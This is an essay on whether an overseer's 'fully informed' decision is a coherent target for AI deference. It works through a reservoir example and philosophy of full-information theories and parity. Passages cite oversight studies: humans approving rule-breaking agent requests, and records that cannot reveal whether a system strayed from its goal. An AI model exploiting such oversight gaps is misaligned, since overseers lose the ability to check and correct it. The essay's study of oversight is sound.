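# Is a fully informed overseer's decision a well-defined target for AI deference?

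## What it means for an AI to defer to an informed overseer

In AI safety research, an AI system defers when it acts on a person's decision instead of its own. The person or group whose judgment the system must follow is its overseer. The overseer may decide directly, for example by approving or refusing an action the AI proposes, or the AI may predict what the overseer would decide and act on the prediction. Deference guards against an AI being wrong about what people want, but it causes problems when the AI knows more than the overseer. A natural solution is for the AI to do what the overseer would decide with complete information. This assumes that there is a single such decision, which the AI could get right or wrong, and there are reasons to doubt that.

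Suppose an AI runs a reservoir for a water manager. It is spring, the water is high, and the AI can hold the water or release some or all of it through the outlet gates. Water held behind the dam goes to farms in the summer. Water released now floods a wetland downstream, where birds breed only in years with a spring flood. If the AI holds the water and storms follow, the surplus will run down the spillway, the concrete channel that carries overflow past the dam, and nobody has checked under the concrete for years. The best choice depends on a fact, whether the spillway is sound, and on a preference, how much the farms matter relative to the wetland.

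Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, model deference mathematically. At each step, their artificial agent either picks an action or asks a mentor, who may be a human, to pick one. The mentor policy is the rule that gives the mentor's action for each possible history of the agent's actions, observations and rewards. The agent does not know this policy at the start, so it assigns probabilities to candidate policies and updates them whenever the mentor picks an action. It asks when a policy drawn from these candidates has a clearly higher expected reward than its own cautious plan. Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent asks less and less often and, in the limit, does at least as well as its mentor.

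### Why her actual decision is a poor target

A guarantee that the AI will do as well as its mentor is modest if the mentor cannot see the danger. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who watches and steps in may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to a critical failure. At the reservoir, suppose the AI has readings from sensors beneath the spillway which show that water has washed out the ground there. The manager has not seen the readings, but she has seen a letter from the farmers' association, and she tells the AI to hold. If the AI obeys, it puts the valley at risk by following a decision she would quickly reverse if she saw the readings.

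Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, works through an invented case of this shape with numbers. A warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator on the floor cannot see. By her values the move is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, and stopping the robot is worth 0. She puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30%. For her, then, the move is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, and she lets it go ahead. There is no flaw in her reasoning. She knows what each outcome is worth to her, the robot knows which outcomes to expect, and a good choice needs both. (This is also why the robot cannot simply drop the operator and rely on its own knowledge.)

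Software developers who use coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on a person's behalf, already work in the operator's position. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about the agents' permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Among all 115, 62.6% had doubts about the actions that agents claimed to take. However, 73.0% believed that they fully understood their agents. But respondents were rating their own understanding, and almost half of the interviewees, who discussed this for half an hour or more, described theirs as partial or absent.

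More careful reading would help only up to a point. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that two runs of a system can leave identical records even though the system kept to its goal in one and strayed from it in the other, so nobody who reads only the record can tell which run it was. They compare the record to a bibliography entry, which looks the same whether or not the paper exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts a further limit, that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. A deferring AI will therefore often have to act on a prediction of the overseer's decision, and somebody has to specify which decision it should predict.

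### The substitute: what she would decide with full information

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI could follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, her informed preferences, her interests, or values in the moral sense. An AI that follows informed preferences does what the person would want it to do "if I were rational and informed". This is the substitute target, and it gives the right result about the spillway, because a manager who had the sensor readings would release the water. Gabriel grants that the target would avoid many errors that come from missing facts and bad reasoning, but notes that nobody can observe an informed preference directly. Someone has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences people actually show, and choosing the filter takes further judgment. He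 adds, following Hume, that full information is compatible with any ends at all, including harmful ones. An informed decision could therefore be definite and still be bad, which is a separate objection from saying that no such decision exists.

An overseer is fully informed when they understand everything that bears on the decision. The definition has to include understanding because a person can receive every relevant fact and understand none of them. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) observes that a human who understands nothing about an AI's output can satisfy an oversight scheme that requires only approval or rejection.

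*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows that overseers can receive information without understanding it. In its experiment, 80 volunteers reviewed requests from an AI agent whose user had set a rule, for instance that an outside auditor should get only summary totals. Some requests broke the rule in a way that only the agent's earlier steps revealed. In the auditor case, the file had a harmless name and an approved recipient, but the agent had built it from raw invoice rows. Reviewers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55.0% of the rule-breaking requests. Those who also saw the user's rule, the exact action and a complete log of the agent's steps approved considerably fewer, but still 32.5%.

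### Writing the decision down

Hossain and colleagues gave another group the same facts as the log, but with the relevant steps grouped under a sentence that stated their combined effect. This group approved 24.2% of the forbidden requests. After adjustment, that was 7.9 percentage points lower than the log group's rate, but the difference may be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, and the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance. Still, the comparison isolates the route by which a person gets information, meaning the order, the wording and the experiences through which she learns it, which the phrase "full information" leaves out. Order alone can matter, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that people agree more readily with an AI's decision when they see it before forming their own.

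Experiences can also change the manager's values. Suppose she learns about the farms by living with farming families for a month, or about the wetland by spending the month there with the people who count the birds. Either month would teach her facts, but it would probably also cause a value shift, a change in what she cares about for its own sake. Her values would have shifted if she came home newly caring about the wetland itself, but not if she only learned that it has rare birds, which she already cared about. A value shift cannot happen in Tong's warehouse, because the model holds the operator's values fixed while her beliefs about the shelf change. With the robot's knowledge, she would therefore make only one decision, to stop the robot.

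The remaining ingredient is the idealization, a specified way of improving a person before asking what she would decide. She might be given more facts or more time, or made calmer or more consistent in her judgments. Gabriel's word "rational" refers to one such idealization.

We can write the overseer's decision as D(i, r, z), where i is her information, r is the route by which she got it, and z is the idealization. D gives an action, which at the reservoir is to release the water, hold it or release part of it. Her decision today is D with her current information, the route she actually took and no idealization. The substitute target replaces i with full information, F, but D(F, r, z) gives an action only once r and z are also specified.

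Let R be the set of admissible routes and Z the set of admissible idealizations. The informed decision is well defined if there is an action *a* such that

D(F, r, z) = *a* for every r in R and every z in Z.

If there is no such action, a weaker condition may still hold. Collect all the actions that D(F, r, z) yields as r and z vary. The collection may contain several actions and yet leave at least one option out. Her informed judgment then fails to select an action but does exclude one, and an AI that took the excluded action would be in error. Here is how the manager might decide at the reservoir, with the idealization held constant:

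| What an inspection would find | After a month with farming families | After a month at the wetland |
|---|---|---|
| The spillway would fail in the next storm | release | release |
| The spillway would survive a small overflow only | part | release |
| The spillway is sound | hold | release |

If the spillway is about to fail, she would make the same decision on both routes, because people live below the dam and neither month would make her indifferent to them. If the spillway would survive a small overflow, the two routes lead to different actions, but both rule out holding the water. If it is sound, the routes lead to opposite decisions, and a month divided between the farms and the wetland might well lead to a partial release, so no option is ruled out. Whether the target is well defined therefore depends on the decision.

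The answer also depends on how much R and Z admit. Most people would exclude routes that involve lies, threats or sleep deprivation, but both of the manager's months pass that test. A designer could make the informed decision well defined by admitting only one route, such as a ten-page briefing, but the designer's choice of briefing might then determine the manager's "own" informed decision. A mentor policy doesn't solve this problem. Its inputs are histories, so it can give one action after the month on the farms and another after the month by the wetland, to the extent that the history includes those months. It doesn't specify which history the AI should use.

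### Unknown and indeterminate

An AI can be unsure of D for two reasons. The manager may have a settled view that the AI has not yet discovered, for example that she would never let the farms lose more than a tenth of their summer water. Her decision is then unknown, and more questions or observation would reveal it. The decision may instead be indeterminate, meaning that there is no correct answer to discover. In either case, the AI might predict that she would release with probability 60%.

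Philosophers of language have disagreed since around 1970 over whether one of the sentences "if the manager were fully informed, she would release" and "if the manager were fully informed, she would not release" must be true. Robert Stalnaker held that one must be, a principle known as conditional excluded middle, and David Lewis denied it. Both assessed such sentences by considering, among the possible situations where the if-clause holds, those most similar to the actual one. Lewis allowed ties, so if she releases in some of the most similar situations and holds in others, both sentences are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives his example, taken from Quine, of the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. If they had been compatriots, it seems wrong to say that Bizet would have been Italian, and just as wrong to say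 that Verdi would have been French. Stalnaker replied that "most similar" is vague, that each way of making it precise makes one sentence or the other true, and that it is indeterminate which. Judgments about coins support him. Most people give a 50% chance to "if someone had flipped this coin, it would have landed heads" and 50% to the same sentence with tails. Since the two cannot both be true, the chance that one of them is true is 100%. According to *Talking about worlds*, even Lewis conceded that denying both members of such a pair sounds like a contradiction, and Todd, Rabern and Schwarz report in *Illusions of Commutativity* that Stalnaker's principle has lately gained in popularity. Neither view helps an AI at the outlet gates much. Even if Stalnaker is right that one of the sentences about the manager is true, the AI has no instruction to follow where it is indeterminate which.

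### Three threats to a single answer

The idea of an informed decision has a problem, but the spillway example so far doesn't show it. The manager lacks a fact that the AI has, and she would act on that fact once she knew it.

Information can change what the overseer values. The manager who returns from the farms and the manager who returns from the wetland may agree on every figure for crop losses and nesting pairs but still decide differently, so D(F, r, z) varies with r. Neither can correct the other by pointing to a mistake. A written report would not avoid the problem, because it is also a route, and it may leave out things that a month's visit would teach her, such as what it is like for a family to lose a year's crop. It is disputed whether such experience counts as information that bears on the decision or as an influence that an AI should screen out.

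Some choices depend on preferences that no fact settles. Even if the manager is left as she is, sent nowhere, and given the complete figures for every option, she may still have no view on how many hectares of failed crop one breeding season is worth. D(F, r, z) then has no single value, even though the route and the idealization are both fixed. If she picks an option because the gates have to be set by evening, her choice need not show that she preferred it all along.

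People also dispute what an ideal overseer would be like. The manager grew up among the farmers, and the thought of facing them upsets her. One adviser to the dam authority might say that the AI should ask what she would decide if she were calm and impartial, and that version of her might release the water for the wetland. Another might object that loyalty to her neighbours is part of the judgment the authority hired, and that a manager without it would be a different person. The loyal manager would hold the water back, so D(F, r, z) now varies with z. Asking what a rational manager would choose does not settle the matter if "rational" has to cover the choice of ends as well as means, because that conception of rationality is, as Gabriel says, contested and indeterminate.

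## Philosophical arguments: when learning the facts changes what a person values

Philosophers met the water manager's problem in a debate about what makes a person's life go well. One simple answer is that her life goes well when she gets what she wants, but people often want things out of ignorance. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines wanting to see a man hanged and then learning that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. Many philosophers have therefore counted only the desires that a person would have with full information. Their theories are about what is good for the person herself, whereas the manager decides for a whole valley, but both need full information to lead to one verdict. (Whether she has any reason to follow that verdict is a separate dispute.)

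### Two definitions of an informed verdict

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), defined the good as what a person would want after a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Velleman (1988) describes the procedure, the person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind every piece of information whose content could affect a particular desire, drawing on the science of her day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. Suppose the manager dislikes the wetland because a swan attacked her there when she was a child. If the dislike would fade after she thought often and vividly about how rarely swans hurt anyone, then the dislike is irrational by Brandt's definition.

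Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, instead imagines an ideal adviser, A+, who is an actual person, A, given unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and flawless reasoning about means to ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse and that clear fluids would help, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. It matters that A+ is advising A rather than choosing for himself, because their needs differ. For instance, A+ has no use for more information, but he may well want A to look for some.

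In terms of D(F, r, z), Brandt describes a route, while Railton mostly describes an idealization and leaves open how A+ comes to know everything. That gap is harmless if Railton is right that A+ responds to facts about what is good for Lonnie. In his view, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because of A+'s wishes. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. An ideally informed person would give a certain rate of decay a probability of one fifth because the laws of physics make it one fifth, and she would presumably arrive at that number whatever order she learned the physics in. Railton's critics doubt that a person's values are like decay rates in this respect.

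### The same fact in different forms

Velleman objects that Brandt's procedure can produce different desires from the same facts. Nobody can think about a fact without representing it in words, numbers or images. The manager might think of a failed harvest as 400 hectares of lost barley, as a map with the dead fields shaded, or as a photograph of a farmer standing in one of them. All three are accurate, and she can make each one vivid. If the photograph makes her want to hold the water and the number does not, her "rational" desires depend on which one she used, and the facts give her no basis for choosing. Repetition probably makes this worse, since going over the photograph fifty times will strengthen its effect. She could go over all three, but she would still have to decide how often and in what order.

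The objection is that the manager may have more than one informed decision. If two accurate representations of the same facts lead her to different decisions, and there is no reason to prefer either representation, more research by the AI will not reduce the two decisions to one. Experiments would be needed to find out how often the way a fact is represented changes what people choose.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) offers material for a reply, although Sobel is also one of the best-known critics of full-information theories. He was answering David Enoch, who had asked in 2005 why anyone should improve a person's desires if those desires are what make things good for her. Checking a watch's batteries makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If whatever the watch showed were automatically the right time, the batteries would not matter. Sobel answers that the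 improved person does have an independent fact to get right, which is what each option would really be like. He compares improving her desires to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours, keep her equally hungry, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can do this without knowing which flavour will win.

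Sobel's standard would rule out some routes without anyone having to look at the result. For example, it would exclude a photograph of the worst-hit farmer if the photograph led the manager to think that every farm looked like that. It helps less when the photograph and the number are both accurate and each conveys something that the other leaves out. The ice cream test also works only because a spoonful of one flavour does not permanently change the taster's preferences among the others. Sobel uses the test only to illustrate how a procedure could be principled, and he says that he is not trying to answer all the earlier criticisms, among which he lists Velleman's, Loeb's and his own.

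### Knowing what many lives are like

His own criticism was that nobody could accurately forecast every option. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach "unworkable". To compare the lives open to her, a person has to know what each would be like, either from reports or by living them. Sobel argues that reports are not enough because she can only evaluate some lives by living them. If she lives them one after another, the earlier ones affect her experience of the later ones. After living through several possible first kisses, for example, she can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody. She might instead forget each life after living it and recover all her memories at the end. But she would then recall a sheltered life as someone who also remembers many others, which may be nothing like having lived it. The process might also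 drive her mad. Sobel's underlying point, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, is that the limits which full information removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, illustrates the argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. A person has to be sympathetic to appreciate the first and obtuse to appreciate the second. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so "chameleon-like" that they would have no personality left with which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her argument applies only to theories that require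 a person to know everything about her options. Rosati might accept a theory that defined "full information" as everything the person is capable of knowing.

On other replies, the adviser doesn't have to live the lives. *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of Sobel's argument by the writer Gwern, describes a 2006 dissertation in which Anton Tupa argues that one can judge a life without error from facts about it, because knowing what something is like adds nothing important to the evaluation. Gwern traces much of the force of Sobel's argument to the premise that the adviser must never make a mistake. Without that premise, an adviser could have incomplete knowledge and still be right about most things. We can rank two days without living either, as in a comparison by a commenter on the outline between Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, and Bob, who spends it being beaten up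 by angry baboons.

I don't think there is much doubt about Alice and Bob, and most decisions an AI would refer to an overseer don't require anything close to a survey of all possible lives.

The manager has to understand only a failed harvest and a lost breeding season, not every life that she or anyone else might lead. Where the argument does apply, it shows that humans cannot reach an informed verdict, or that none exists if the adviser really is impossible, but it does not show that there are several informed verdicts.

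Loeb adds two difficulties. The first is that a person would need lifetimes to learn enough. Gwern replies that this is a limit of human minds, and that a more powerful mind need not share it. The second is that Brandt's restriction to the science of the day would make a person's good change whenever science did, which Loeb finds implausible. This may be a serious problem for a theory of what is good, but an AI at the outlet gates has to act at some particular time, and it can use the evidence available then.

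L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) brought the problem into the theory of rational choice. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way, such as the taste of an unfamiliar fruit. Paul argues that someone who has never had a child cannot know what being a parent would be like for her, so she cannot choose by comparing what her life would be like with and without a child. Richard Pettigrew, among others, replies that she can treat the value of parenthood to her as an unknown quantity and estimate it from the testimony of people who resemble her. If that works, the epistemic half of Paul's problem is about prediction, and an AI with thousands of such reports might predict better than she can.

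### When learning changes the learner

Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences, as having a child often does. These experiences pose a harder problem, because even a perfect forecast would not settle which option to choose if the person would rank the outcomes differently afterward. Rosati begins with choices of this sort, between a secular and a religious life or between the arts and business. Whichever path we take, we will come to value some of what it contains.

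Rosati's point about perspective applies to learning as well as to living. What the manager takes from a fact depends on what she already notices and cares about, and fully taking in a fact may change both, so that she hears the next one differently. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that she starts by giving the wetland a weight of 0.5 and the farms the rest, and that each month away moves her halfway towards the view of the people she stays with. A month on the farms lowers the wetland's weight to 0.25, and a month at the wetland then raises it to 0.625. In the other order, it rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. She knows the same things either way, but she favours the wetland in the first case and the farms in the second. If she keeps alternating, the weight never settles and ends up swinging between one third and two thirds. Her factual beliefs need not depend on order in this way,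 since updating probabilities by Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever order the same evidence arrives in.

Railton saw the difficulty and suggested two ways to meet it. The first is to extrapolate to A+ step by step. We can often say how a person's desires would change if she learned one thing, as with Lonnie and the milk, and a large change in belief is a series of small ones. This might work if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, which Railton admits is "a big 'if'". His second suggestion is that desires vary systematically with beliefs. People who come to believe similar things tend to want similar things, so fixing all of A+'s beliefs might fix his desires too. But a tendency allows exceptions, such as the two managers who agree on every figure and still disagree about the gates. People may also come to believe similar things because they already want similar things,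 in which case we can learn little from the correlation about what full information would do.

Another option is to do without the adviser. A comment on Gwern's outline proposes consulting the facts about a person that explain how her informed selves would respond, and Railton himself thought that a general theory of how beliefs and desires vary together could replace A+. This would help an AI that cannot send anyone on a month-long visit. However, the facts about the manager include that she would favour the farms after one sequence of visits and the wetland after another, and explaining this disagreement does not establish which side is right.

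A different reply is to discount changes in values that do not count as learning. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks whether Sobel's objections also apply to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky points out that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea. He does not want that to count as a reason to give him heroin, so he suggests that the AI should model how his present values judge the experiences he might have. Railton also worried that informing a person may disturb the interests one is trying to measure, and he called for a "perturbation theory" to deal with this.

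The heroin case is easy because almost everyone can see that the drug corrupts the user's judgment. People disagree about whether a month with farming families does the same. Deciding whether to exclude its effect means choosing an idealization, and Joe Carlsmith and others have argued that the facts alone do not determine which one to choose.

The same problem arises over time, even if the manager takes a single route. An ideally informed person's outlook may change from year to year, and Sobel objects that she then has many informed selves whose advice may conflict. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why full information does not prevent this. Experiences cause preferences without dictating them, and nobody can ever have all the information that comes from living through another moment. Picking her self at one date would produce a single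 verdict, but there seems to be no good reason to pick that date.

Some people accept this result and deny that it is a defect. The commenter who wanted to do without the adviser also says that if some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. Just as a good definition of baldness does not classify every head as bald or not bald, a good account of what benefits a person may have to leave some pairs of lives unranked. This seems right as far as it goes, but accepting it means conceding that there is no single verdict in those cases. There is still a verdict wherever the informed selves agree, as they do about a spillway that is about to fail.

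### Combining the verdicts

An AI that has to act in the remaining cases could combine the informed selves' verdicts. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* considers doing this with a parliament, an idea it takes from Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates versions of a person who have developed from different starting times and along different paths, appoints some of them, and lets them vote and trade. The parliament gives one answer instead of many, and no member has to remember more than one life, which avoids Sobel's amnesia problem. But the answer depends on which members are appointed. The essay notes that if most possible lives would drive the person insane, choosing members at random might lead to "a vote by the mad". In the reservoir case, a parliament with more members from the farm route than from the wetland route will tend to hold the water.

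Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), gives a more exact method for an individual whose values change. Each of her past, present and future selves assigns a utility to every outcome, and she chooses by a weighted average of them. Suppose that the manager used to care mainly about the farms, is torn at present, and expects to care mainly about the wetland after she moves there next year. With a sound spillway, her selves might value the options like this (the numbers are invented):

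| Self | Hold | Release part | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Present | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Future | 0 | 6 | 10 |

With equal weights, the averages are 5, 6 and 5, so she should release part of the water. If her future self gets 70% of the weight, her present self 20% and her past self 10%, the averages are 2, 6 and 8, so she should release all of it. If the past and future selves swap weights, she should hold the water. The three selves' numbers also need a common scale. Doubling all of the future self's numbers changes the equal-weight averages to 5, 8 and about 8.3, so she should release all of the water instead of part of it.

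Pettigrew's method gives a definite answer once the weights and the scale are set, and it makes explicit that the answer depends on them. The manager could not learn the weights from more information about harvests or birds. If she sets them, she makes a further judgment about which of her selves matter, and if the AI's designer sets them, the AI is deferring partly to the designer.

### What an informed self can pass on

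Shemmer tries another way to recover a single verdict, by limiting what the informed self may recommend. He argues that a theory like Railton's must be determinate because it defines a person's good as the outcome of a procedure, and a procedure with no definite outcome defines nothing. He then asks how an informed self could reasonably want her actual self to acquire a new desire. Acquiring a desire unconnected to anything the actual self knew or wanted would be a psychological rupture that no reasonable adviser would wish on her. If the informed self instead imagined the actual one as already knowing everything, the two would be the same person and advice would have no purpose. Shemmer concludes that an informed self can recommend only desires that she could justify to the actual self, or at least to someone the actual self has good reason to trust.

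This condition rules out much of the advice the informed self might give. She can tell the actual self that a glass holds petrol and not gin, because others can check the glass and he already wants to live. If she has come to prefer vanilla ice cream to chocolate, she cannot give him a similar reason to choose vanilla, because her new taste came from eating it and does not follow from anything he wanted. Nor can anyone verify her claim that a mango gives exactly the delight he once got from something else. Her preferences may also keep changing, so she cannot base stable advice on them. The condition allows only advice that combines the actual self's aims, or aims he ought to have, with publicly available information about how to achieve them.

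In the reservoir example, this restores agreement between the two routes. The manager who comes back from the wetland can pass on the nesting figures, which will count if the actual manager already cares about rare birds, but not her new love of the place. Likewise, the manager who comes back from the farms cannot pass on her new loyalty. Once both leave out their value shifts, they have the same facts to report to the same person.

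Shemmer thinks the drawbacks are large. In one example, a man wants to see an action film, sees it and has a terrible time, though he would have enjoyed a drama. No information available beforehand would have justified a change of mind, since he wanted a good action film and this was one. In a more serious example, a bigot's hatred of gay people runs through his deepest emotions and desires, but his informed self has lost the prejudice after two weeks stuck on an island with a gay person.

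Shemmer expects his readers to agree that the man would be better off without it too. But the man would conclude that his informed self had been bewitched or had lost his mind, so he could not accept any justification. On this reading, the change is therefore not part of his good. Shemmer leaves open whether to give up the theory or the intuition.

An AI designer faces the same choice. A target that uses only checkable facts and the overseer's existing aims is much closer to being well defined than Brandt's or Railton's, and it would still have the AI release the water if the spillway were failing. But it would also preserve any prejudices she started with, unless a further standard determined which aims she ought to have. And it gives an answer only where her existing aims settle the question. If the spillway is sound and she has never decided how many hectares of barley a breeding season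 is worth, she still won't know what to do with the gates after both returning managers have told her everything they are allowed to say.

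## Philosophical arguments: choices that the facts leave open

Suppose the manager stays at her desk with complete and accurate figures, an inspection has found the spillway sound, and nothing she reads changes what she cares about. She can hold the water to save the farms' 400 hectares of barley or release it so the birds can breed this season, but not both. She understands both outcomes and still can't say which is better.

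This could mean four things. The manager may be indifferent, judging the two outcomes exactly as good as each other. Her preferences may be incomplete, so that she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. The options may be on a par, the philosopher Ruth Chang's term for options that are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Or she may have no preference until someone asks for one, and then construct it from whatever she has in mind. Some of these can be true together. For example, parity is a relation between the options themselves, so it might explain why her preferences are incomplete.

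If she is indifferent, the AI can do either and she will have no complaint. The other cases are harder.

### The small-improvement argument

There is a simple test for indifference. Imagine that the farmers' association offers to line a leaking canal, so that the water behind the dam would save 405 hectares instead of 400. Call plain holding A, holding with the lined canal A+, and releasing B. The argument then runs:

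1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B. By step 3 it is not. A and B are therefore not equally good.
5. A is therefore neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

A twenty-pound note and two tens fail step 3 because they are equally good to most people, so adding a pound to either side makes that side better. The manager would choose the lined canal over the leaking one without hesitation, but five more hectares don't help her judge what a breeding season is worth.

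In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) traces the argument to a 1974 paper by Ronald de Sousa and defends it against the objection that the person simply doesn't know which option is better. Her example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. You taste both, and neither tastes better. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but the pie still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. If the improvement is too slight for you to be sure of, you can add more cream. You have the final authority on which dessert tastes better to you, so you haven't missed some hidden fact about them.

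The manager has no such authority over whether a breeding season is really worth 400 hectares, and she could be wrong about it. Chang replies that the manager needs only enough certainty to act, like someone who is sure enough that they turned off the kitchen lights not to go back and check. But Chang also accepts that more certainty is needed when more is at stake, and a critic may doubt that anyone could be certain enough when the stake is a valley. The objection is weaker if the question is what the manager prefers, since she is the best authority on her own preference, and an AI would be trying to predict that preference.

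### Parity and commitment

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argued that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good, because they can stand in a fourth relation, being on a par. *Hard Choices* explains this relation in terms of the difference between the options. If one option is better, the difference favours it. If they are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference is not zero, but it favours neither. Chang expects parity when options differ greatly in kind but are similar in overall value, like two student essays that both deserve a B, one original but poorly developed and the other solid but unoriginal. A difference in kind is not enough, since a thimbleful of sorbet is still worse than a large slice of pie. Likewise, a manager who sacrificed 400 hectares for a single nest could not use parity as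 an excuse.

Two options can each be on a par with a third without being on a par with each other. Releasing is on a par with both plain holding and holding with the lined canal, but holding with the lined canal is better than plain holding. An AI that gave the same score to any two options on a par would have to score all three equally, so its scores wouldn't reflect the one comparison the manager is sure of.

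Chang thinks such options are comparable mainly because people choose between them rationally. Joseph Raz holds that people can choose rationally even between incomparable options. If a pear and a banana are incomparable, he says, wanting the pear is enough to make taking it rational. Chang answers that if the person already counted that want when comparing the fruit, Raz counts it twice, and if not, he is describing a different choice.

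When options are on a par, Chang thinks a person can rationally do one of two things. She can drift, by taking an option because it is easiest or will please her parents, without committing to it. Or she can commit herself to something about one option, which gives her a reason she did not have before. If the manager commits herself to the birds' breeding season, she may then have most reason to release the water. Her commitment makes this true, whereas reading the sensor data only tells her what was already true. Her other reasons limit this power, so no commitment could give her most reason to hold water behind a failing spillway.

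The idea that people can create reasons by an act of will is controversial. Chang defends it by arguing that people would otherwise only discover and obey their reasons, and would have no part in determining what they have most reason to do. Her account is most persuasive for decisions about a person's own life, such as whom to marry or whether to become a philosopher or a lawyer. But the manager decides for other people, and a farmer who loses his crop could fairly ask why the manager's commitment should count against him.

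### The rival view: vagueness

Some philosophers think we can explain these cases without a fourth relation. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, argues that the indeterminacy of "better than" is often vagueness, like that of "bald" or "red". In one of his examples, a government has to decide whether to preserve a stretch of rainforest or open it to commercial exploitation. Exploitation is better if the economic benefits would be enormous, and preservation is better if they would be minute. Somewhere in between, there may be no determinate answer. The reservoir case is similar. We can imagine versions in which holding the water saves anything from one hectare to 10,000, and compare holding it with releasing it in each. The manager's 400 hectares fall between the clear cases.

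Broome considers two accounts of that zone. On the first, it is false that holding is better and false that releasing is better, as step 1 of the small-improvement argument says. On the second, each claim is neither true nor false. His argument for the second account starts at the edge of the zone. It is hard to believe that holding suddenly becomes better at exactly 612 hectares, say, so the edge should be blurred. At a point in the blur, it is false that releasing is better, but not false that holding is better. Broome thinks this is enough to make holding better. He compares it to naming a suburb of Canberra after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. Suppose the candidates are Exe and Wye. If "Wye is the greater" is false and "Exe is the greater" is not, the suburb should go to Exe. The first account therefore gives the zone sharp edges. Anyone who finds sharp edges implausible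 should accept the second account, on which the whole zone is vague.

If so, steps 1 and 3 of the small-improvement argument are not strictly true, and its conclusion doesn't follow. Luke Elson produced a counterexample to Broome's principle about Exe and Wye, and Broome later accepted that the principle has exceptions. But the vagueness view can survive without the principle, and Elson defends it that way in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*. Rabinowicz (2009) is more doubtful. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, he builds a model in which some comparisons are vague, but in others neither option is better and the two aren't equally good, even though nothing is vague.

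Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, acknowledges that most philosophers who write about these cases favour indeterminacy, and that the small-improvement argument alone does not rule out vagueness. She replies that stipulation can settle a vague question but not a hard case. It is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, but if we stipulate that he is, the question is settled. If someone stipulates that investment banking is a better career than interior design, which is better remains as open as before. This difference is real, but a defender of vagueness could attribute it to the stakes. If baldness entitled people to a pension, a man who narrowly missed out would not think that a stipulation had settled the question.

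On either view, more data about barley or birds will not produce an answer, but the views differ about what the AI may do next. Chang thinks that if the case were vague, it would always be permissible to settle it arbitrarily, and she takes this as a reason to think that hard choices are not vague. Broome says only that when neither candidate for the suburb is greater and they are not equally great, perhaps one should toss a coin, or perhaps some other procedure would be right.

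### AI that recognises hard choices

In Oxford in February 2025, Chang presented a proposal for AI design based on parity. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang argued that AI designers make two mistakes about human values. They use measurable stand-ins for values, as when a hiring program looks for applicants whose CVs resemble those of current staff. They also assume that, of any two options, one must be better or the two must be equal. In *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview with Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, she said that ethics, law and economics all rest on the second assumption. A program built on this assumption can recommend either option or call them equal, but it cannot report that the choice is hard. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices, and says that how the options compare is never enough to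 make it permissible to settle such a choice by tossing a coin.

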